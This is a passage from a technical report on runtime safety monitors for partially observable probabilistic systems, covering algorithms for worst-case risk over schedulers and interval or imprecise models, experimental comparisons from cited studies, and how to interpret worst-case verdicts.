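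The search can often stop much earlier. For a fixed scheduler $\sigma$, the expression $\Pr_\sigma(\text{danger and }\tau)-\lambda\Pr_\sigma(\tau)$ is a straight line in $\lambda$. If the same scheduler attains the maximum at both ends of the interval, no other scheduler's line can rise above its line in between. That scheduler therefore attains the trace risk, and the monitor can calculate its ratio directly.

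For the trace off, off, off, the first midpoint is 1/2. The best scheduler at that midpoint is "move, move", with a value of −2/64, so 1/2 becomes the upper bound. At the next midpoint, 1/4, the best scheduler is again "move, move", with a value of 1.5/64. After these two tests, the monitor has identified this scheduler as the worst case and calculates its risk as 5/14.

Češka and colleagues also use the size of $V(\lambda)$ to tighten the bounds. Dividing it by the largest and smallest possible probabilities of the trace gives the minimum and maximum distance between the trace risk and $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1/4$ in the example, the trace has a probability between 14/64 and 36/64, so the risk lies between 1/4 + 1.5/36, or about 0.29, and 1/4 + 1.5/14, or about 0.36. For exact results, they sometimes test the fraction with the smallest denominator in the interval instead of a number near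 the middle. If the model's probabilities and state risks are fractions, the trace risk is too, so the search eventually reaches it.

*noDice* (2026), which analyses probabilistic programs with open choices, lists the restart construction and this bisection method as the two generic algorithms for conditional reachability in MDPs.

### Schedulers that make the trace impossible

The equivalence behind the test holds only for schedulers under which the trace can occur. Under any other scheduler, both probabilities are zero, so the expression is zero for every $\lambda$. Suppose the light can never be on in A, B has a state risk of 1/2, and the trace is off, on. The system must be in B, so the trace risk is 1/2. With $\lambda=0.6$, the expression is 3/8 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.0375 for an agent that moves. An agent that stays makes the second reading impossible, so the expression is 0, which is higher.

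This doesn't affect an alarm that requires the risk to be strictly above the threshold, because a value of zero is not positive. But the monitor can no longer distinguish a risk of exactly 0.6 from a lower one. Early stopping also fails, because the best scheduler would be "stay", whose ratio is zero divided by zero.

Češka and colleagues therefore remove these schedulers before the calculation. They collect every state that the system can visit under a scheduler that makes the trace impossible, and call this set the *initial component*. Any scheduler under which the trace can occur must have some chance of leaving the set. They replace the set with a single starting state in which the agent must choose one of the exits. This may change the maximum, but not its sign. In the example, the only exit is to move, so the result is −0.0375 and the monitor correctly reports that the risk is below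 0.6. Removing the initial component can also make the model much smaller.

### Filtering and unrolling in the 2021 experiments

Junges and colleagues implemented filtering and the restart construction on top of Storm, a probabilistic model checker. For each model, they simulated 50 traces of up to 500 readings, with the agent choosing its actions at random with equal probability. The monitor had one second to compute the risk after each reading. If the monitor took longer, the trace counted as a failure.

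The models came from three families. AIRPORT is a finer version of the landing scenario, and in AIRPORT-B the sensor switches at random between two hidden states. In REFUEL, a robot on a grid may run out of battery, and REFUEL-B again adds a two-state sensor. In EVADE, the monitored robot may collide with another robot. The monitor for EVADE-I sees everything except the other robot's current intended direction. The monitor for EVADE-V sees the other robot only when it is within range.

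The table shows how many of the 50 traces each method completed up to 100 and up to 500 readings. Filtering here includes removing interior beliefs. The exact solver uses exact policy iteration, and the approximate solver uses optimistic value iteration.

| Model | States | Filtering | Unrolling, exact | Unrolling, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRPORT-A | 20,910 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
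| AIRPORT-B, smaller | 20,232 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| AIRPORT-B, larger | 41,820 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 11 | 50 / 50 |
| REFUEL-A | 45,073 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| REFUEL-B | 90,145 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 46 | 50 / 50 |
| EVADE-I | 377,101 | 50 / 50 | 49 / 45 | 47 / 43 |
| EVADE-V, smaller | 1,001 | 26 / 25 | 50 / 50 | 48 / 47 |
| EVADE-V, larger | 2,161 | 1 / 1 | 50 / 49 | 36 / 35 |

The number of states in the model is a poor predictor of how well filtering works. Filtering completed every trace of EVADE-I, the largest model, but only one trace of the larger version of EVADE-V, which has less than a hundredth as many states. Its performance depends on how many states remain possible after a given trace and how much the agent's choices affect their probabilities. In AIRPORT-A, the choices barely change the belief, and after 100 readings the monitor stored 4.5 beliefs on average and never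 more than seven. In EVADE-V, the other robot could be in many places while it was out of view. The hidden sensor state in AIRPORT-B probably causes a similar problem, since the monitor has to track it along with the vehicle's position.

Removing interior beliefs was essential. Without it, filtering completed no AIRPORT-A traces at all, and only one of the 50 REFUEL-A traces.

Which solver did better on the unrolled model depended on the benchmark. On the larger AIRPORT-B model, the approximate solver completed all 50 traces of 500 readings and the exact solver only 11. On the larger EVADE-V model, the exact solver completed 49 and the approximate solver 35. Junges and colleagues explain that an unlikely trace makes the restart model numerically difficult for methods based on value iteration, but not for exact arithmetic. This numerical difficulty is a drawback for a safety monitor, because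 unusual readings may be a sign of trouble.

The unrolled models stayed fairly small because the readings rule out most states at each step. For EVADE-I, the unrolled model had 332 states on average after 100 readings, compared with 377,101 in the original model.

### Speed and accuracy in the 2026 experiments

Češka and colleagues compared the threshold test and bisection with restarts on 318 benchmarks, with a limit of ten minutes each. Some benchmarks came from runtime monitoring and others from communication protocols and Bayesian networks. Both methods ran inside Storm and used the same preprocessing, including removing the initial component.

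For the threshold problem in exact arithmetic, the new test was more than twice as fast on many benchmarks and over a hundred times as fast on some. The largest gains came from acyclic models with a large initial component. On these models, the new method needs only a backward pass, while the restart method must repeatedly solve large systems of equations.

Computing the exact risk was harder. Plain bisection timed out on 106 benchmarks and the restart method on 60, probably because the exact answer can be a fraction with an enormous denominator. Early stopping reduced the timeouts to nine, since the monitor no longer has to find that fraction by searching. Adding the tighter bounds to early stopping raised them to 57.

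With ordinary floating-point numbers, the methods differed mainly in accuracy. The restart method gave wrong results (generally a relative error above one in a thousand) on 171 of the 318 benchmarks, while bisection with early stopping gave none. Storm's standard floating-point setting uses value iteration without a guaranteed error bound. On benchmarks where this gave wrong results, optimistic value iteration tended to time out. A risk computed with restarts and ordinary value iteration is therefore not a safe basis for an alarm. The 171 errors can't be used to estimate how often a monitor in service would be wrong, because Češka and colleagues deliberately selected difficult instances of the monitoring models.

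Češka and colleagues then repeated part of the 2021 study, using ten traces of 250 readings per model. The table gives the average and longest times, in seconds, for a whole trace, including a verdict after every reading.

| Model | Threshold test | Restarts with new preprocessing | 2021 construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRPORT-B | 0.42 / 0.54 | 6.71 / 12.2 | 21.7 / 23.9 |
| EVADE-I | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.35 / 0.44 | 1.37 / 2.67 |
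| EVADE-V | 0.86 / 1.71 | 6.62 / 24.8 | 17.6 / 54.1 |
| REFUEL-A | 0.29 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 1.39 | 3.38 / 6.13 |

On average, the new test was 12 to 52 times as fast as the 2021 construction. Part of this gain comes from the preprocessing, which made restarts about three times as fast on their own. Even on EVADE-V, the slowest model, a verdict took about 3.4 milliseconds on average. The longest times matter more for a monitor in use, because one late verdict can leave no time to go around. The slowest trace on EVADE-V took 1.71 seconds with the new test and 54.1 seconds with the 2021 construction.

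### When filtering is still the better choice

Češka and colleagues did not include filtering in their comparison, so nobody has yet measured it against the new test on the same machine. In theory, filtering should still do better when a system runs for a long time and its belief set has few vertices. A monitor that receives ten readings per second has a trace of 36,000 readings after an hour, and the backward pass must reprocess all of them for each new verdict, whereas a filter only updates its current list. In the 2021 experiments, no filtering update for EVADE-I at 500 readings took longer than about 0.01 seconds, while the slowest exact calculation on the unrolled model took 0.90 seconds, close to the limit.

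Filtering also suits a monitor that has to report several kinds of danger, because it can assess them all from one list of vertices, while unrolling requires a separate calculation for each kind.

An engineer could also combine the two methods, because the belief set after a trace depends only on the belief set at an earlier step and the readings since then. While the list of vertices is short, the monitor can filter and discard old readings. When the list starts to grow, the monitor can store the current vertices and the readings that follow, unroll the model from each vertex along those readings, and report the highest risk. Readings from a precise sensor sometimes leave only one possible state. The belief set then has one member again, so the monitor can delete the stored readings and go back to filtering.

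## When probabilities or observation times are uncertain

A belief set can also arise when nobody makes a choice. Take the agent out of the two-state example, so that the system moves from A to B by chance alone, and suppose an engineer knows only that the probability $q$ of this move is between 0.1 and 0.4. After the readings off, on, on, the forward algorithm gives B the probability

$$\frac{12q-3q^2}{1+10q-2q^2}.$$

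The risk rises from 13/22, or about 0.59, at $q=0.1$ to 12/13, or about 0.92, at $q=0.4$. The midpoint $q=1/4$ is equivalent to the earlier fair coin toss, so a monitor that uses it still raises no alarm, even though the risk could exceed the threshold of 0.9 given what the engineer knows.

A model of this kind is an *interval HMM*. In the definition Skurka and colleagues use, each transition probability and each state's starting probability has a lower and an upper bound, but the observation probabilities are exact. An engineer unsure of a sensor's error rate can still express this uncertainty by splitting each state into one state per reading, which turns the error rate into a transition probability.

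Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all ordinary HMMs whose probabilities lie within the intervals, and let $R_H(\tau)$ be the expected state risk that the forward algorithm computes for the HMM $H$. The monitor reports

$$M(\tau)=\max_{H\in\mathcal{H}} R_H(\tau).$$

If $\mathcal{H}$ contains the HMM that describes the real system, this maximum includes that HMM's risk. The monitor therefore never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor that knows the true probabilities.

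Skurka and colleagues compute the risk by treating the interval HMM as an MDP in which an imaginary agent picks the probabilities. In the example, the agent has two actions in state A, with $q=0.1$ and $q=0.4$, and it can produce any value in between by choosing randomly between them. Unrolling then works as before. A state with many successors can have very many extreme distributions, but a backward pass needs only the one with the highest value. To find it, the pass assigns each successor its lower bound, then distributes the remaining probability in order of value, highest first, up to each one's upper bound. With the intervals [0.2, 0.5], [0.1, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.4], listed from the highest value to the lowest, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

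### Learning the intervals from runs

Skurka and colleagues learn the intervals from simulated runs in which the learner can see the system's states. An engineer first lists the states and works out which transitions are possible, for example from the laws of motion. Each possible transition starts with the interval $[\epsilon, 1-\epsilon]$ for some small $\epsilon$.

The update rule comes from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022). Suppose new runs visit a state $N$ times and go from there to a particular successor $k$ times. In the simplest version, the bounds $L$ and $U$ on that transition become

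$$L'=\frac{nL+k}{n+N},\qquad U'=\frac{nU+k}{n+N}.$$

The number $n$ is the *strength* of the old interval, roughly the number of visits it counts for, and it grows by $N$ after the update. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and an initial strength of 5, a transition that occurs on 19 of 95 visits has an updated interval from 0.19 to 0.24. If it occurs on one of five visits, the observed frequency is the same, but the interval is from 0.11 to 0.60. The monitor therefore allows a wider range of probabilities for transitions from states that the runs rarely reached.

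Skurka and colleagues store two strengths for each interval. They use the larger while new data agree with the current intervals and the smaller when they conflict, so that conflicting data shift the interval faster. The lower bounds never fall to zero, so a transition can't become impossible merely because it never occurred in the data. But a transition the engineer left out of the model stays impossible.

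As the number of runs grows, the intervals converge to the true probabilities and the monitor converges to the ideal one. However, *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that the learned model need not contain the true one at any given time. This is because, under the formula, the width of an interval shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, while the random error in an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. If the true probability is 0.25 and the single strength starts at 5, the interval contains the true value about one time in three after 95 visits and about one time in twenty after 10,000.

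The misses become very small, so they don't contradict convergence. But the proof of caution assumes that the true HMM lies within the intervals, so it does not cover a monitor learned this way from a finite number of runs. Experiments would be needed to show whether such a monitor is cautious in practice.

### Steering the simulations

Ordinary simulation spends most of its time in common situations, where the intervals are already narrow. Skurka and colleagues therefore choose new simulations according to how uncertain the monitor's verdicts still are:

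1. Sample some traces, and compute the lowest and highest risk that the current intervals allow for each.
2. Stop if the average gap between the two is below a chosen limit.
3. Otherwise, take the traces whose gap is above the limit and cut each one off at several points between its start and its end. For each shortened trace, draw a hidden state according to its probability given those readings.
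4. Start new simulations from the drawn states, update the intervals, and repeat the test on the uncertain traces together with some fresh ones.

This requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state, which is easy in software and usually impossible with a real aircraft.

A gap can be wide because it is uncertain which state the system has reached or how dangerous that state is. Skurka and colleagues also tried a version that distinguishes these two causes. If the uncertainty is about the danger of a state at the end of the trace, the new simulations start from that state. Otherwise, they start from the beginning. This version did only marginally better on average.

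Steering helped much more on one model than on another. On a version of EVADE-V with part of the state hidden from the learner, it reduced the final average distance from the ideal monitor's risk from 0.075 to 0.047. The steered monitor matched the unsteered one after exploring about two thirds as many states. On a landing model with 1,170 states, the distance fell only from 0.014 to 0.012.

### How the learned monitors performed

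The study used six models: a snakes and ladders game with 101 states, two versions of EVADE-V, and three versions of the landing scenario, the largest with 21,520 states. The traces had 10 to 125 readings, and the monitors estimated the risk over the next 5 to 35 steps. Most tests used 500 traces, and the researchers ran each method ten times. For some models they added a "coarse" variant, which withholds part of the state from the learner.

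They compared the interval HMMs with two methods that learn a monitor from data without a model of the system. One was a simple regression, and the other was *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out data to put a statistical margin around a trained model's predictions. The trained model here was a neural network. Both methods received as many samples as the interval learner.

The table gives the missed-alarm and false-alarm rates, averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. Even the ideal monitor misses many alarms, because the average includes thresholds so high that almost no trace triggers an alarm. A good cautious monitor should have a slightly lower missed-alarm rate than the ideal monitor.

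| Model (missed / false alarms) | Ideal monitor | Interval HMM | Regression | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRPORT-A, 1,170 states | 0.725 / 0.164 | 0.713 / 0.174 | 0.748 / 0.165 | 0.383 / 0.503 |
| AIRPORT-A, coarse | 0.713 / 0.167 | 0.675 / 0.197 | 0.754 / 0.172 | 0.317 / 0.591 |
| Snakes and ladders, coarse | 0.689 / 0.043 | 0.671 / 0.053 | 0.866 / 0.063 | 0.506 / 0.493 |

Conformal prediction missed the fewest alarms, but its false-alarm rate was around one half. Skurka and colleagues attribute this rate to the method's assumption that the system itself behaves deterministically. Regression missed many more alarms than the ideal monitor on snakes and ladders, but came close to it on the landing model. The comparison also favours interval HMMs because their learner knows the states and possible transitions in advance, so the results reflect that knowledge as much as the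 use of intervals.

Comparing the interval HMM with an ordinary HMM that takes its probabilities directly from the observed frequencies is a better test of the intervals. On the smaller EVADE-V model, the ordinary HMM had almost the same average rates as the ideal monitor, 0.761 for missed alarms and 0.171 for false ones. But it underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, usually by a small amount. The interval HMM almost always overestimated the risk. It had a lower missed-alarm rate, 0.706, but a higher false-alarm rate, 0.214.

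The ordinary HMM made much larger errors on a model built to be hard to sample. This model has 15 sections that runs rarely enter, and a distinctive trace leads to each. With only a few samples from a section, the ordinary HMM sometimes learned badly wrong probabilities and rated high-risk traces as low-risk. The interval HMM overestimated the risk because its intervals stayed wide in those sections. Since the model was designed to cause this failure, the result is weak evidence of how often it would happen in a real system.

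On the coarse version of snakes and ladders, the interval HMM also underestimated the risk on a noticeable number of traces, and at some thresholds it missed more alarms than the ideal monitor. Convergence is guaranteed only if the model has the right states. When an important variable is hidden from the learner, the next step may depend on more than the model's current state. The learner then averages over situations that differ in danger, and more data only narrow the intervals around that average.

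The more cautious interval HMM is also slower. On the larger EVADE-V model, with 2,161 states and traces of 12 readings, one estimate took 20 milliseconds with the interval HMM, 1.8 with the ordinary HMM, 1.6 with conformal prediction and 0.003 with regression. Skurka and colleagues had not optimised the interval monitor for speed.

Learning was harder to scale, and it did not finish within the 12-hour limit on the full version of the largest landing model. For that model's coarse variant and for the landing model with 10,760 states, every method produced monitors far from the ideal one. The researchers suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that dangerous runs were too rare. Junges and colleagues had monitored much larger models in 2021, but with known probabilities.

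### A fixed probability or a changing one

An interval such as "between 0.1 and 0.9" can mean that the true probability is a single unknown number, or that it may change from one step to the next. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. A dented rotor blade makes the drone drift with an unknown probability that stays the same throughout the flight. Wind also makes it drift, but with a probability that changes as the wind does.

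The difference can have a large effect on the risk. Suppose a system remains in its current state with probability $p$, where $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise enters a risky state. The risky state lasts for one step and leads to a safe final state. The readings carry no information. To be in the risky state after exactly two steps, the system has to stay once and then leave. If $p$ is fixed, the probability of this is

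$$p(1-p)\le 0.25,$$

with the maximum at $p=0.5$. If the probability may change, the worst case is 0.9 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, which gives $0.9\times 0.9=0.81$. After ten steps, the two maxima are about 0.04 and 0.35.

Skurka and colleagues define their monitor as a maximum over HMMs with fixed probabilities, so it should report 0.25. But their algorithm first unrolls the model, making a separate copy of each state for each time step, and chooses probabilities for each copy independently. It therefore computes 0.81. The algorithm can also use different probabilities for the past and the future, because it computes each state's worst-case risk beforehand without requiring the probabilities that best explain the trace.

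The monitor is still conservative, since allowing the probabilities to change can raise the maximum but never lower it. But its polynomial running time applies to changing probabilities, and some of its false alarms may come from scenarios that a fixed probability rules out. Narrow intervals reduce the difference between the two maxima. If $p$ is between 0.49 and 0.51, the maximum is 0.25 when $p$ is fixed and 0.2601 when it can change. In the example with the light, the maxima are equal because the highest $q$ is the worst choice at every step.

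The distinction is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect some standard problems. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) proves that both meanings give the same bounds on the probability of *eventually* reaching a target. For that problem, the best choice in a state never depends on the time, so there is no reason to change it. A monitor, however, has to evaluate the risk at a particular moment, after a particular number of readings, and the best choice can depend on how many steps remain.

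Bovy and colleagues show that this distinction also affects planning under partial observability. In one small model, the planner can guarantee an expected reward of 66⅔ if the unknown probabilities are fixed, but only 65½ if they can change. They also find that it can matter whether the planner or the adversary moves first. Order doesn't matter for a monitor, even if its model has both intervals and open choices, because it finds the worst case by maximising over both, and two maximisations give the same result in either order.

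Papers increasingly state whether uncertain probabilities stay fixed during a run or can change at every step. In *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) and *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), the environment can choose new probabilities at every step. The introductory text *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts with an adversary that fixes the probabilities before the run and covers changing probabilities separately.

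Both 2026 papers on robust POMDPs also assume that the uncertain probabilities can vary independently for each state and action, as the intervals in an interval HMM can. This assumption can also cause false alarms. If one camera fault raises the error rate in every state, the true error rates rise and fall together, but separate intervals allow the highest rate in one state to occur with the lowest in another.

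Computing the exact maximum for a fixed probability is awkward with the methods described so far, because the possible beliefs need not form a convex set. In the example, $p=0.1$ and $p=0.9$ both give the risky state a probability of 0.09 after two steps. An equal mixture of these beliefs also gives the risky state 0.09, and it gives the initial state 0.41. The only fixed $p$ that gives the initial state 0.41 is about 0.64, but it gives the risky state 0.23, not 0.09. A filter would also have to store which $p$ led to each belief, because the same $p$ must apply at the next step.

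One way around this is to replace the interval with a finite list of candidate models. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) studies planning with such a list and shows that this is a special case of planning in a single POMDP with a set of possible initial beliefs. A monitor can use such a list by running the forward algorithm once for each candidate HMM and reporting the highest risk. This keeps each probability fixed within a model and lets the engineer specify faults that affect many states at once. However, the bound is guaranteed only if the true model is on the list.

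### Credal sets and imprecise HMMs

Statisticians have studied similar models for longer, under the name imprecise probability. They call a closed, convex set of probability distributions a *credal set*, and the belief sets of an MDP are examples. *An Efficient Algorithm for Estimating State Sequences in Imprecise Hidden Markov Models* (De Bock and De Cooman, 2012) defines an *imprecise HMM* by a credal set for the initial state, one for the next state given each current state, and one for the observation in each state. An interval HMM is the special case in which intervals define the credal sets for the initial and next states, and the observation probabilities are exact.

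Models with unknown probabilities differ in what those probabilities may depend on. *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets* (De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues, 2010) describes *strong independence*, under which an imprecise model amounts to a collection of precise models with the same structure. For an imprecise HMM, each precise model may use different transition probabilities at different steps, but these probabilities can't depend on how the system reached its current state. This assumption fits when a true model exists but the engineer lacks the data to identify it.

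De Cooman and colleagues argue that an expert's opinion may itself be imprecise, with no true model behind it. They therefore prefer a weaker assumption, *epistemic irrelevance*. It means that once the current state is known, learning the earlier states and readings doesn't change the *set* of possible distributions for the next state. The distribution that applies may still depend on the past. Similarly, the hidden driver in the landing scenario can act on a memory of earlier events.

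The two assumptions give the same trace risk. A credal set is convex, so it contains every average of its distributions, and the averaging argument that removed the scheduler's memory applies here too. The worst case therefore never requires memory, and the unrolling algorithm gives the correct bound under either assumption.

This holds only because the state risk depends on the last state. If an investigator wanted to know whether a fault was already present at the start, the distributions at later steps could depend on the starting state, and epistemic irrelevance could give wider bounds. De Cooman and colleagues report no difference when reasoning runs forward from the evidence, and they used simulations to measure the extra imprecision when it runs backward.

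The weaker assumption can make computation easier. For tree-shaped networks of variables, such as an HMM, De Cooman and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows linearly with the number of variables. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* notes that the corresponding problem under strong independence is NP-hard in general, so computer scientists expect no polynomial-time algorithm for it. Monitoring the current state is easier because both assumptions give the same answer.

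In an imprecise HMM, a reading can also be impossible under some of the models. De Bock and De Cooman describe two conventions for this case. Regular extension discards those models, as the vertex-tracking monitor does. *Natural extension* is more cautious and allows every distribution if even one model gives the reading a probability of zero. A monitor based on it would then report the largest state risk in the model. This problem doesn't occur in an interval HMM whose lower bounds are all positive, because the same traces are possible under every HMM within the intervals.

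*Prevent* uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the most likely path. When probabilities are imprecise, there may be no single best path, so De Bock and De Cooman's main result is an algorithm that returns every path that no other path beats under all the distributions in the model. Its running time grows at worst with the square of the trace length and the cube of the number of states, and roughly in proportion to the number of paths it returns. An operator could tell from a long list that the data don't determine what happened, which *Prevent*'s single path can't show.

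### Readings with uncertain times

So far, this report has assumed that the system moves in steps, with one reading per step. But machines and stockrooms can change at any moment, and a log may record only that an inspection took place in the first week of January. *CTMCs with Imprecisely Timed Observations* (Badings, Volk and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for *continuous-time Markov chains* (CTMCs), in which the system stays in each state for a random length of time before moving to another.

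Their running example is a stockroom that holds up to two items. Items arrive at a rate of 3 per unit of time while there is space, and leave at a rate of 2 while there is stock. An observer can see only whether the room is empty. Suppose it is empty at time 0 and the observer finds it not empty at some time between 0.2 and 0.8. If the observation was at 0.2, the probability that only one item is there is about 0.75, because a second has had little time to arrive. At 0.8, it is about 0.47. The risk of running out soon therefore depends on the exact observation time, which isn't in the record.

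Stoller and colleagues handled gaps of unknown length by averaging over the possible lengths, which requires a probability for each. Badings and colleagues instead look for the highest risk over all permitted observation times. They build an MDP in which each state pairs a system state with a time. Each action selects the time of the next observation, and the transition probabilities depend on the time elapsed since the previous one. Each possible sequence of observation times then corresponds to a scheduler. A run restarts if it contradicts an observation, as in the construction for ordinary traces.

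Some schedulers in this MDP don't correspond to any possible record. For example, a scheduler could choose an early second inspection if the room holds one item and a late one if it holds two, but a real inspection takes place at one time regardless of the hidden stock. Badings and colleagues call a scheduler *consistent* if it chooses the same next time in all states that share the current time. They know of no efficient way to optimise over consistent schedulers only, so they optimise over all schedulers. This gives a valid upper bound, which may exceed the true maximum.

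A time window contains infinitely many moments, so the MDP has infinitely many states. To make it finite, Badings and colleagues divide each window into parts and merge all the times within a part. Each transition then gets an interval that covers its probability for every pair of times in the two parts it connects. The upper bound is the probability of visiting the next state at some point in the possible range, and the lower bound is the probability of being there at the earliest point and staying until the latest. The result is an interval MDP whose highest risk is never below the true one.

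The algorithm then splits the parts that the worst scheduler uses, which narrows the intervals, and repeats the calculation. It also computes a lower bound by making a scheduler consistent. If the scheduler chooses different times in states that share a time, the algorithm imposes the most common choice. The gap between the two bounds shows how much precision the approximation has lost.

In the experiments, the bounds were often close. For a 74-state model of system failure, the highest probability of failure within the next 50 time units was between 0.962 and 0.964 given one record, and between 0.071 and 0.072 given another. The bounds were further apart for a model of two queues, at 0.130 and 0.163.

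These calculations took far too long to use during operation. Most runs lasted between 10 and 20 minutes, even for the three-state stockroom. For a model with 576 states, two rounds of refinement took 49 minutes and left bounds of 0.731 and 0.782. Badings and colleagues name real-time monitoring as the natural next step. The method also requires that the time windows don't overlap, so that the order of the readings is known. It therefore could not handle messages that arrive out of order without reliable time stamps.

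## What a worst-case verdict claims

The monitor reports a maximum, whether the open choices belong to a driver, to an interval or to a log with vague dates. After off, on, on in the two-state example, it reports a risk of 21/22. The argument that the real risk is no higher has three premises:

1. The model contains the real system. Its probabilities are right, and one of its schedulers describes what the agent actually does.
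2. Every scheduler is possible.
3. No scheduler is more plausible than another.
4. Therefore the real risk is at most the highest risk under any scheduler, which is the number the monitor reports.

The conclusion follows from the first premise alone. If the real agent follows one of the schedulers, the maximum risk over all of them is at least the risk under that one. The other two premises explain why the monitor considers so many schedulers and treats them all alike. If they are false, the bound still holds, but it may be far above the real risk.

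"Real risk" here means the expected state risk given the readings, under the real scheduler, which can differ from the risk of the system's actual state. Skurka and colleagues remark that even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk, because it has only the observations. The bound applies to the average over many runs. If the same agent took part in thousands of approaches, and we selected those in which the monitor's latest report was at most 0.1, their average state risk would be at most 0.1 in the long run.

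Weather forecasters call a similar property calibration, meaning that it rains on about 10% of the days for which they forecast a 10% chance of rain. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, find that the obvious version of calibration for sets of probabilities is a very weak requirement, so they also require that no other calibrated rule gives smaller sets. The one-sided version above is also weak, because a monitor that always reports the maximum risk would satisfy it.

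### When the model is wrong

Suppose the light is on in state A with probability 1/20, but the model uses 1/4. If the agent always moves, the real risk after the readings off, on, on is 465/466, or about 0.998. The monitor still reports an upper bound of 0.955. No reading will reveal the mistake, because every trace is possible under both probabilities.

An engineer who doubts the 1/4 can replace it with an interval, which makes the model more likely to contain the real system but also raises the bound. If the engineer keeps widening the model, it eventually allows everything, and the monitor always reports the largest state risk.

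The premise also assumes that there is a true model for the set to contain. If the intervals express the inherently vague expert opinion that De Cooman and colleagues have in mind, there may be no true value of the risk for the reported number to bound.

### A reading the worst agent almost never produces

Suppose an agent can wait or cross. Waiting leads to a safe state that always shows the reading $z$. Crossing leads with probability one in a million to a dangerous state that also shows $z$, and otherwise to a safe state that shows a different reading. The monitor receives $z$.

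If the agent always crosses, $z$ can only have come from the dangerous state, so the monitor reports a risk of 1. An agent that crosses with probability $p$ produces the risk

$$\frac{p\cdot 10^{-6}}{(1-p)+p\cdot 10^{-6}}.$$

This risk is about one in a million for $p=1/2$ and only about one in a thousand for $p=0.999$. It exceeds 1/2 only if the agent crosses in all but about one run in a million. The verdict of 1 therefore depends on an agent that almost never produces the reading the monitor received.

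This happens because the projection discards how likely the trace was under each scheduler. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) illustrates the problem with a robot that falls downstairs carrying 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake is broken or ten are, and a passer-by reports that the first 990 are intact. That report is more than $10^{21}$ times as likely if one is broken as if ten are, but updating each hypothesis separately leaves both in the set, as before.

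The verdict is correct for an agent that always crosses. Whenever $z$ appears with that agent, the system is in danger and a silent monitor would be wrong. But with that agent $z$ appears in only one run in a million. An engineer who wants few undetected dangers per run, and doesn't need a bound after every trace, loses almost nothing by ignoring the verdict.

Ignoring every improbable trace would be a mistake, though, because after 100 noisy readings, every trace may be extremely improbable under every scheduler. The monitor should instead compare how probable the trace is under each scheduler.

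### Priors and likelihood cut-offs

One way to use that comparison is to put a prior probability on the schedulers and average over them. For the agent that waits or crosses, a uniform prior on $p$ gives a risk of about one in a million after $z$.

Choosing the prior is difficult. For the sequence off, on, on in the two-state example, three priors look neutral. The earlier agent that tosses a coin at every choice gives a risk of 0.833, and the one that tosses once at the start gives 0.808. An agent with one fixed probability of moving, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, gives 0.825. All three risks are below the alarm threshold of 0.9 and are too low if the real agent always moves. A prior gives the right average risk over agents drawn from it, but doesn't bound the risk for any particular agent.

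Small changes in a prior can also change which decision is best. Halpern and Leung's robot can carry on, go back for new cupcakes, or open the box and count. With their payoffs, counting is best if one broken cupcake and ten broken cupcakes are equally likely. If one broken cupcake has probability 0.51, the robot should carry on, and if ten have probability 0.51, it should go back.

A likelihood cut-off keeps the maximum but removes schedulers that predicted the trace badly. Kovach (2021), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, studies a rule that, translated to monitoring, keeps a scheduler $\sigma$ only if

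$$\Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\tau)\;\ge\;\rho\cdot\max_{\sigma'}\Pr\nolimits_{\sigma'}(\tau).$$

Setting $\rho=0$ gives the ordinary worst case. Setting $\rho=1$ keeps only the schedulers that made the trace most likely, which is the maximum-likelihood rule from *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993). The table compares the rules on the waiting-or-crossing example and two traces of the two-state example.

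| Trace | All schedulers | Cut-off $\rho=1/2$ | Cut-off $\rho=1$ | Fair-coin prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1 | about 0.000001 | 0 | about 0.000001 |
| off, on, on | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| off, off, off | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.14 |

The cut-off doesn't change the verdict after the readings off, on, on, because the agent that always moves is both the most dangerous and the most likely to produce those readings. The cut-off lowers the risk only when the most dangerous agent fits the readings poorly.

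With a cut-off, the monitor's guarantee no longer covers real agents that fail the test. If the agent always crosses, every appearance of $z$ is dangerous, but the monitor reports almost no risk. A small $\rho$ does not ensure that such failures are rare, because the largest probabilities of different traces can come from different agents and add up to far more than one. The real agent may therefore fail on many traces.

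Comparing each scheduler with one fixed reference agent, such as one that flips a fair coin, solves this problem. Every trace on which the real agent fails the test is less than $\rho$ times as likely under the real agent as under the reference agent. The reference agent's probabilities for all traces of a given length sum to one, so the real agent fails at that length with probability less than $\rho$. The bound therefore holds at that length in all but a fraction $\rho$ of runs, whatever the agent does.

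Either cut-off is easy to add to the linear program for the trace risk. The scale $t$ in that program is one divided by the probability of the trace, so the cut-off is an upper limit on $t$. Adding a cut-off to a filter is harder, because the filter would have to store the likelihoods that the projection normally discards.

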